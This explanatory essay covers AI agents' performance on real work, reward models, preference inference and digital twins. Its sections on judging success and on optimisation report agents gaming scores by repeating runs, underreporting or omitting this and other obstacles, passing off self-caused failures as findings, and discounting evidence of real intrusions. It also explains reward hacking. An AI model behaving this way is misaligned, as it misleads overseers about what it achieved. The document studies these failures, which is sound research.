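A person had to coach π0.7 through cooking a sweet potato, but AI agents that work on computers usually plan their own steps. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why sales fell in March. Before opening any files, the agent has to predict which ones might hold the answer. If the March file covers only three weeks, it has to notice that the missing data makes the total too low. It also has to judge when its explanation is good enough for the owner to act on. In a long task, an early mistake such as overlooking the missing data can make all the later work wrong, much as small errors add up in a robot's world model.

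### Six models try to do a research group's work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

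*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored AI agents' work against the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to an agent. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, at 65 percent each.

The agents did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

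In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports the November results for six models, including the two newest. None of them met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

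A score of 82 percent can still leave a lot of work for a person. If a report has to meet 50 requirements and meets 41, someone must check all 50 to find the nine it missed, and those nine may be the hardest. But the test was strict, because the models, unlike a new employee, could not ask a colleague what a good chart looks like and revise a first draft. The tasks also came from a single small organisation. Progress has still been quick. When one of Epoch's researchers tried to automate his job in February 2026, AI failed every task.

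### Judging whether the goal has been met

GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the output limit was partly a failure to notice that something had gone wrong. Agents can also misjudge, or misreport, whether they have succeeded. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper by humans that neither model had seen.

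Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gains on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. The researchers put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that broke the rules of the task.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method has no effect. The models' written reasoning showed that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

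The models therefore correctly predicted how repeating the runs would affect the score, but they didn't pursue what the score was supposed to measure, or even report that they hadn't achieved it.

The human paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without mentioning the source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method, but stopped after several bad results.

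AI agents still sometimes give incomplete reports of ordinary work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises "professional outputs that match industry standards", but in two of the company's tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Agents may also misjudge what their actions will affect. Anthropic's September 2026 review of cybersecurity incidents found that Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation discounted evidence that they were breaking into real systems.

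### How long a task can an agent finish?

The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that models can complete by how long the tasks take people. In its original study, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid people to attempt the tasks, with a bonus for speed or success, and stopped them after eight hours. It took the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Models then attempted the same tasks with no time limit.

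METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time people need to complete a task, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50 percent time horizon. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model will succeed at 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

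The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, both released in 2025. It doubled about every seven months. By March 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

Recent estimates are much less certain because the test has relatively few tasks that are too hard for the latest models. METR (2026) warned in January that this was true even of its enlarged set. In February it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The forum post also notes that the horizon for 80 percent success was no longer rising as fast as the one for 50 percent. Some of its readers suspected that noise had inflated the newest figures.

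A horizon of 14 hours also doesn't mean that a model can replace a person for 14 hours of ordinary work. METR chose its tasks to test skills in research and software engineering. Unlike the shop owner's question about March, each task has an answer that METR can score.

### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of occupations. Experts wrote tasks based on their own work, other experts completed them, and a third group compared the results with a model's without knowing which was which. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that each comparison took about an hour. In the first results, from 2025, the human experts won narrowly. The models lost mostly because they formatted their work poorly or didn't follow instructions exactly, and less often because of factual errors. By December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had beaten or tied the experts in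 70.9 percent of comparisons.

Results were very different on the Remote Labor Index, also from 2025, which consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent in the early results completed 2.5 percent of the projects to an acceptable standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent. About 46 percent of the failures were below professional quality, and another 36 percent were incomplete or in an unusable form. Much stronger agents have come out since these results.

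Both tests use paid work, so the difference probably comes from what each one requires. A GDPval task includes the necessary files and a clear description of the result, and the model gets credit for beating one expert's version. A freelance project can involve many files and several kinds of software, and a client may reject all of it over one broken part. Epoch AI concluded in a February 2026 report that tests of "economic value" track usefulness, but their tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

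The choice of fields matters too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval picks fields by their share of the economy, even though AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them. Their own test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on it, although it was 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Two tests of professional work published in the same month could therefore lead a buyer to choose different models.

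### Running a shop

In all these tests, the agent receives a task and is done when it returns the result. Running a business has no such end point. The owner has to keep predicting what customers will buy, what suppliers will charge and whether there will be enough cash to pay them.

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and described the results in *Project Vend*. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a cola that staff could get free from a nearby fridge. It lost the most by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid.

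Some of these were failures to predict what people would pay, but others had a different cause. For example, a customer pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discount, but offered it again within days.

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Newer models and better tools had largely ended the losses, and making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped a lot. Staff could still talk it into bad ideas. For example, it was ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Those models are now more than a year old, so a current one might do much better.

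The July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* describes a test of whether models learn from experience, in which they repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch had seen little evidence that they did. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, agents wrote down a game's rules and used them on later levels. However, a rule that is always true is easier to recognise than a strategy that works only slightly better than another.

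### Right once and right every time

Someone who gives an agent a month of work needs to know how often it will get ordinary things wrong. A score from a single try can hide this. Suppose a model answers 97 percent of easy questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails the same 3 percent, it will get the other 97 percent right five times in a row. If its mistakes are random, it will get only about 86 percent (0.97⁵) right five times in a row.

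Random mistakes are harder to plan around, because a user can't prevent them by avoiding one kind of question.

Simple errors seem to be getting rarer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, meaning one as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds that it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, though no longer mainly because of simple errors. But an error too rare for one user to notice can still cause an agent to fail when it takes thousands of steps.

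### Why code and mathematics come first

Agents have made their most impressive progress on tasks where someone can check the result quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests work with ordinary computer programs. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, but Epoch found the same pattern in its own tasks.

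Quick checks help in training, because a program can grade millions of attempts and reward the successful ones. They also help during the work itself, since an agent that runs its code and sees an error can fix it. And they let an agent succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt works with probability p, the attempts are independent and the check is perfect, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

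1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 89 percent. Real attempts often share the same mistake, so the gain is usually smaller. But a low success rate can be good enough when the check is reliable. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that only 35 of 322 proteins shaped by GPT-6.2 (11 percent) attached to their targets, but a laboratory test can identify those 35.

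A poor check removes much of this advantage. When p is 0.2, a check that passes every good attempt and a quarter of the bad ones will pass as many bad attempts as good ones. Models in Epoch's study preferred their own output to better human work, and an agent with this bias is a poor check on its own attempts.

Some results fit the explanation less well. Rebuilding an existing program is among the easiest work to check, because the copy should do what the original does. Yet when Epoch and METR let models spend weeks rebuilding real programs, some with tens of thousands of lines of code, the best score by July was 56 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx but was bad at software engineering, although code is the standard example of checkable work. Automatic tests can show that a program runs, but they are less useful for judging whether another engineer could maintain it.

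Delayed feedback also matters. In the card game Slay the Spire, players always find out whether they won, but often long after the choice that decided the outcome. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17 percent at the hardest, where top human players win about 85 percent. In the invention test, the agents could calculate their score, but each calculation took a lot of compute and gave a noisy result, and the agents found ways to raise the score without improving the method.

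Models can sometimes do well at tasks that no simple program can check, such as making a clear chart. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Basic charts resemble one another, and models have seen a great many of them, so having plenty of examples may make up for the lack of a quick check. Code and mathematics have both plentiful examples and quick checks, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributes to models' success in those fields.

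A check is also useful only if it measures what the person wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. He also finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants.

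## How do models learn what people want, and what do they get wrong?

No simple program can check whether an apology has the right tone or an explanation suits a nervous patient. To train a chatbot for such work, a company usually starts by training another model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. These scores replace V, the value of an outcome, in the rule for choosing actions.

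### From comparisons to scores

Training starts with people, who read a request and two answers from a language model and pick the answer they prefer. The reward model then learns to give each answer a number, r, so that the gap between two numbers matches how often people choose one answer over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Then the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

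Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B. The fitted gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap reproduces the 60/40 split exactly, but a chatbot that maximises the score will give everyone A, including the 40 percent who prefer B.

Developers usually soften this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to write either answer, and β is the strength of the penalty, then after training

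odds of A = exp((r_A − r_B) / β) = 1.5^(1/β)

With β = 1 the chatbot writes A 60 percent of the time, and with β = 0.1 it writes A 98 percent of the time. But variety alone doesn't help the minority much. A chatbot that picks A at random 60 percent of the time gives people their preferred answer in only 52 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always writes A does so in 60 percent. Doing better requires information about who is asking.

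The score also leaves out how strongly people feel. Answer A might be a technical explanation that 60 percent of people find slightly better and the rest can't follow at all. A still gets the higher score, because the comparisons record only which answer each person preferred. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof that when people differ in ways the data don't record, this kind of training ranks answers by a Borda count, an old voting rule that counts how many comparisons an option wins, not by how much. The paper's own reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and the range tends to split into separate peaks when people disagree. Those peaks can reveal a disagreement, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it.

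### How often the scores are right

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers and count it as right when it gives the preferred answer the higher score (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). Guessing would be right half the time. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports 95.3 percent accuracy for the best reasoning models on the chat part of RewardBench, the first standard test.

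Many of those pairs were easy. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, point out that RewardBench took its worse answers from smaller models, so general quality was often enough to identify the better answer. The follow-up test, *RewardBench 2* (2025), uses new requests written by people, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it, partly because most of its questions offer four answers instead of two.

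Accuracy is also lower on choices people made for themselves while comparing chatbots. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on such choices, leaving out ties. A proprietary model predicted the winner 87.5 percent of the time in mathematics and 72 to 74 percent of the time elsewhere. A public model was right 57 to 71 percent of the time.

Some of this error is unavoidable, because people disagree. On a well-known set of comparisons from Anthropic, according to Wang and colleagues, two people agree only about 63 percent of the time. If a share m of people prefer the more popular answer, two people picked at random agree with probability

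m² + (1 − m)²

This equals 0.63 when m is about 0.755. So even a reward model that always picked the popular answer would match roughly three quarters of individual choices on such data, and an accuracy in the low 70s may be close to the limit.

For the same reason, a model can agree with the majority more often than people agree with one another. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other 56 percent of the time, while a language model agreed with the majority 72 percent of the time. Agreement can be higher on other questions. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that people agreed about 80 percent of the time with a model that ranked answers by how well they followed the company's written rules, although that model had also been trained on data about human preferences.

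### Majority taste and individual taste

If disagreement limits accuracy, learning each person's tastes ought to help. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tried this by splitting the score into a shared part and a personal part:

r_u(answer) = features of the answer · (w + δ_u)

Here w measures how much people in general care about each feature, and δ_u measures how far person u departs from that. The method worked on simulated people who disagreed on 37 percent of the pairs. Shared weights predicted 52 percent of their choices, barely better than guessing, while personal weights predicted 91 percent.

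On two large collections of real people's choices, adding a personal adjustment, δ_u, to the shared weights did not improve predictions. The shared weights alone predicted about 67 percent of choices correctly in one collection and 63 percent in the other. In the first collection, the adjustment didn't help even for people who had made more than 200 comparisons.

People may still want different things. A person's tastes may vary from topic to topic or depend on something the reward model's features don't capture. But when Eldagla and colleagues planted a strong artificial preference in the second collection, their method recovered it, so strong and simple individual tastes would probably have shown up.

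Ma and colleagues built pairs of accurate, relevant answers in which only one met a particular user's criteria. No reward model picked that answer more than 75.94 percent of the time in any subject area. The models had no information about the user in this test, and they probably beat guessing because personal criteria overlap with general quality. Adding the user's past questions made most of the models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often improved, when another model first turned those questions into a short list of what the user was likely to care about.

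### Optimising against an imperfect score

A reward model that is right three quarters of the time is good enough for choosing between two ordinary answers, but it becomes less trustworthy when a system searches for the highest score it can find.

Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error, and that both vary independently on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.5 points above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 points above average. Half of the apparent gain is error, though the chosen answer is still much better than a typical one. Choosing by score fails when the errors can be far larger than the differences in quality. If the reward model gives very high scores to any answer that flatters the reader, choosing the best-scoring answer from a large enough set will select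 for flattery, and quality will fall.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people, and smaller ones learned from its choices. The researchers then picked whichever of n answers a small model scored highest, made n larger and larger, and checked the picks with the large model. The true improvement followed a simple curve:

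improvement = d × (a − b × d)

The distance d measures how far the picks have moved from what the chatbot would ordinarily write, and a and b are constants. Improvement peaks when d is a/(2b) and disappears when d reaches a/b, while the small model's score keeps rising. With reinforcement learning, improvement also rose and then fell. Larger reward models did better, but a developer who watched only the score would not have noticed the decline.

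Researchers call it reward hacking when a system exploits the score. The agents that repeated nearly identical training runs, hoping to get a good result by chance, were knowingly doing much the same thing.

A reward model's accuracy on a test is a weak guide to the quality of the answers it leads to. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy on their test, and again by the quality of the answers each one led to. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the two rankings correlated at 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and at 0.37 when it guided reinforcement learning. For two older tests of personal preference, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. Six models are too few for these figures to be precise.

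### Choices that fit many goals

A system can infer what people want by watching what they do, instead of asking them to compare answers. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out methods for this in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), but found that many different goals can explain the same behaviour. For example, if a person values all outcomes equally, no action is better than another, so that explanation fits anything they do. Ng and Russell had to add assumptions to choose among the possible goals.

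They were still supposing that people choose well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns, what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. Take someone who orders chips for lunch every day:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
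|---|---|
| Chips | Well |
| Salad | Gives in to the smell of chips |
| Nothing in particular | Out of habit |
| Above all, to avoid chips | As badly as possible |

All four rows predict chips at every future lunch, so watching more lunches won't show which one is right. But canteen staff who wanted to help would keep frying chips in the first case and put the salad by the door in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any that fit, so choosing the simplest one may not reveal what the person wants. For example, "This person always wants exactly what they do" requires only a description of the behaviour, whereas a realistic explanation also has to specify which actions were mistakes.

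The hospital records discussed earlier also fitted two explanations that called for different treatment, but a trial could have shown which was right. Here, no experiment on behaviour alone can do that, because the explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so a system has to assume something about when people choose well.

People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and the assumptions usually work well enough. If someone groans after a third bag of chips, for example, they probably didn't want it. Language models are trained on many descriptions of people regretting things, so they may have learned many of these assumptions, and the problem may be milder in practice than the theorem suggests. But they will also have learned people's misjudgements of one another. Reward models rest on a cruder assumption, since the preference formula treats any inconsistency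 as random. If people reliably choose confident wrong answers over hesitant right ones, the formula treats that error as a real preference.

### Engagement and considered preference

Social media companies can't ask users to compare every pair of posts, so they often rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, replies and time spent. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side, either of which may decide whether to keep scrolling. If the average visit grows from 20 minutes to 30, the posts may have become more worthwhile or merely harder to stop scrolling through. The company's figures look the same in both cases, so it can make its users worse off while appearing to please them.

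*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compared the posts Twitter's ranking chose for each participant with the most recent posts from accounts they followed, and asked participants about both. The ranking favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which participants said made them feel worse about that side. Participants did not prefer the political posts the ranking picked.

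Ranking by what people said they wanted would have reduced the anger, but it might also have shown them less from people they disagreed with. Stated preferences are also unreliable, since people may ask for documentaries and then not watch them. But a system trained only on engagement can't distinguish what people value from what they regret watching, because its data doesn't record regret.

### What an instruction leaves out

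People who use a chatbot say what they want, but seldom all of it. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied 1,000 cases from a large Chinese AI assistant in which the user had reacted badly. In 63.8 percent of cases, the main fault was that the assistant wrote too much, misread the user's intention or left the task unfinished. Factual errors were the main fault in 6.8 percent. The true share of factual errors is probably higher, because users can't complain about errors they don't notice, but the assistant evidently displeased many users by misjudging what they wanted.

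An agent can also ask the user what she wants. Suppose she tells it to buy a ticket to Newport, and its best guess about which Newport she means has an 80 percent chance of being right. If a wrong ticket would cost her £50 and she would pay £2 to avoid being asked, guessing costs 0.2 × 50 = £10 on average, so the agent should ask. Once the chance of being right is above 96 percent, it should just buy the ticket. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI assistants. In a small check, people compared the final answers that two versions of an assistant gave to the same question, and judged 39 of 96 pairs equally good. The calculation is easy, but it is hard to use because the agent needs accurate estimates of how likely it is to be right and how much the user would mind a mistake.

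In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions must understand people's intentions and values, because instructions don't cover every situation. The guidance treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on how models should use past conversations and memories to judge what someone prefers.

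According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that only obeys literally or aims for immediate approval fails in cases the user didn't foresee, but one that privately decides what the user "really" wants replaces the user's judgement with its own. If a user asks it to send an angry email, the model may point out that he might regret it, but it should not treat its forecast of his regret as "a decision the user has already made".

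This assumes that what people say is usually good evidence of what they want, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Relying on what people say has an advantage over watching their behaviour, since the person who eats chips every day can say that he would like to stop. It works less well when people haven't thought about what they are asking for, and the warning about the email is meant for those cases. The model has to judge for itself how sure it should be before it interrupts. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A rule about wants also helps only to the extent that the model can follow it, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

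### Wants that the system changes

All of these methods work best if a person's wants don't change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues examine what happens when they do. They represent a person's wants at a given moment as a setting, θ, which can change over time and which the system's actions can affect. The same event can then have different values under θ and under another setting, θ′, and someone has to decide which value counts.

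A streaming service might have a customer who would rate documentaries 6 out of 10 and quiz shows 3, but who after a month of quiz shows would love them and rate them 9. If the service shows her one genre each month, a year of documentaries totals 12 × 6 = 72 points and a year of quiz shows totals 3 + 11 × 9 = 102. A system that maximises her total rating for the year will therefore change her taste, although nobody told it to. Carroll and colleagues show that existing training methods can systematically reward this kind of influence.

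The year of quiz shows is worth only 12 × 3 = 36 points by her original taste, so the service could avoid the problem by always using that taste to measure success. But a piano teacher whose pupil comes to love Bach would also be at fault by that standard. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining success and found that each one either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

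How serious this is depends partly on how much an AI system can change people's views, and experiments have found very different effects for open and covert persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot they had designed and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group had a version that covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The rest had an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

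That one conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 24.9), while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7).

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered it. Low exposure explains only part of the gap between the covert and open effects. On a finer scale of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36. If the covert arguments affected only the 60 percent who saw them, the effect on those people was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06, which is still around a sixth of the open effect. The covert chatbot raised the subject only in passing, and at most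 once in a conversation.

A chatbot's covert slant changed opinions more when people were already discussing the subject. In an earlier stage of the experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to a chatbot about social media and secretly instructed some chatbots to be positive about it. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later. Hidden influence may therefore matter most on subjects that people often bring to chatbots, such as their health or what to buy.

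The 21-point effect may overstate how much open persuasion changes views in the long run, because the researchers measured it right after the conversation, on an issue that few Americans have firm views about. The 1-point effect may be a poor guide to recommendation systems, because participants whose chatbot argued against basic income averaged fewer than two conversations about it in eight weeks, whereas a streaming service chooses what its customers see every evening.

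## How well can a model predict one person's answers, choices and life?

Reward models mostly predict what people in general prefer, and the personal adjustments that Eldagla and colleagues tried on real data did not help. Other researchers have given models much more information about each person, such as a two-hour interview or decades of official records. These models predict survey answers fairly well, choices in experiments less reliably, and events such as a birth or an illness least well.

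### Simulating people from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their lives and their views on society, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a widely used survey of American attitudes), took a personality test and played five economic games for real money.

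To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, and told it to answer a question as that person would. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers withheld the answer they were testing and dropped test questions that overlapped heavily with the interview or other survey questions.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so a simulation whose answer differs from someone's first answer can still be an accurate model of that person. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the survey two weeks later, and participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time.

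| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy on 150 survey questions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency. The best simulation scores 72.8/79.5, or 92 percent, on this measure, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 percent. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency a simulation closes. The best simulation closed two thirds of it.

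A model's accuracy can also exceed a person's consistency, because the model can match the person's usual answer more often than the person repeats it. Similarly, a model can agree with a majority more often than people agree with one another.

Some of the remaining error came from how the models used the information they had. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 69.0 percent when given each person's interview and survey answers. It scored 75.2 percent with the same information after training on other participants' data, including those participants' answers to the test questions.

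The interviews helped partly because they contained some of the answers. The researchers estimated that the interviews directly answered about one in ten test questions and made it possible to infer the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

### Digital twins

A simulation of a particular person is often called a digital twin. Toubia (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, released a public data set for building such twins, with 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions. In a first test, the twins' accuracy averaged 72 percent, which was 88 percent of people's own consistency when they answered the same questions twice.

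Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. These asked, for example, whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Twins built with GPT-4.1 answered the same questions. The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the person's own:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

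If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each question, Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's. A correlation of 0 means the twins' answers gave no indication of who answered higher or lower than others.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
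|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (language model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy can be high even when the correlation is low, because most people's answers are fairly close together. If everyone answers 3, 4 or 5 on the seven-point scale, a model that always predicts 4 will have an accuracy of at least 0.83 without using any information about how people differ.

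The correlation can also improve while the accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins based on all the data might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

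A correlation of 0.2 is low for most practical purposes. If both sets of answers follow a bell curve, it is enough to pick which of two random people gave the higher answer about 56 percent of the time. A company that wants to know which customers will buy a product would gain little from such twins.

The simulations in Park's study distinguished people much better. On survey questions with ordered answers, their estimated correlation with people's answers was 0.64, compared with 0.76 between people's own answers two weeks apart. The simulations may have done better because the test questions were closer to the information the model was given, which included each person's answers to other parts of the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. Peng and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4.1 with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not help, but Claude Opus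 5.5 is newer still, so the model may account for some of the difference.

Even in Park's study, the extra information did not help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with interviews and survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. People's choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.90, so inconsistency can't explain this. Instead, the simulated players tended more than the real ones to choose what would earn them the most money.

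### A model trained on ten million choices

Interviews record what people say about themselves, which may be a poor guide to how they choose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model on people's choices instead. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including everything each participant saw and did. In one, participants learn which trees grow best in which garden by planting them and seeing how many points they get. The collection, Psych-101, has more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the text before it, and called the result Centaur.

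The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average log loss on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

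Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. The changes ranged from a new story for a familiar game to a new kind of task:

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar game, with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

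These are log losses, so lower is better. The psychologists' model did poorly on the second experiment, where guessing would score 1.10, because the researchers had fitted it to a similar game with two options.

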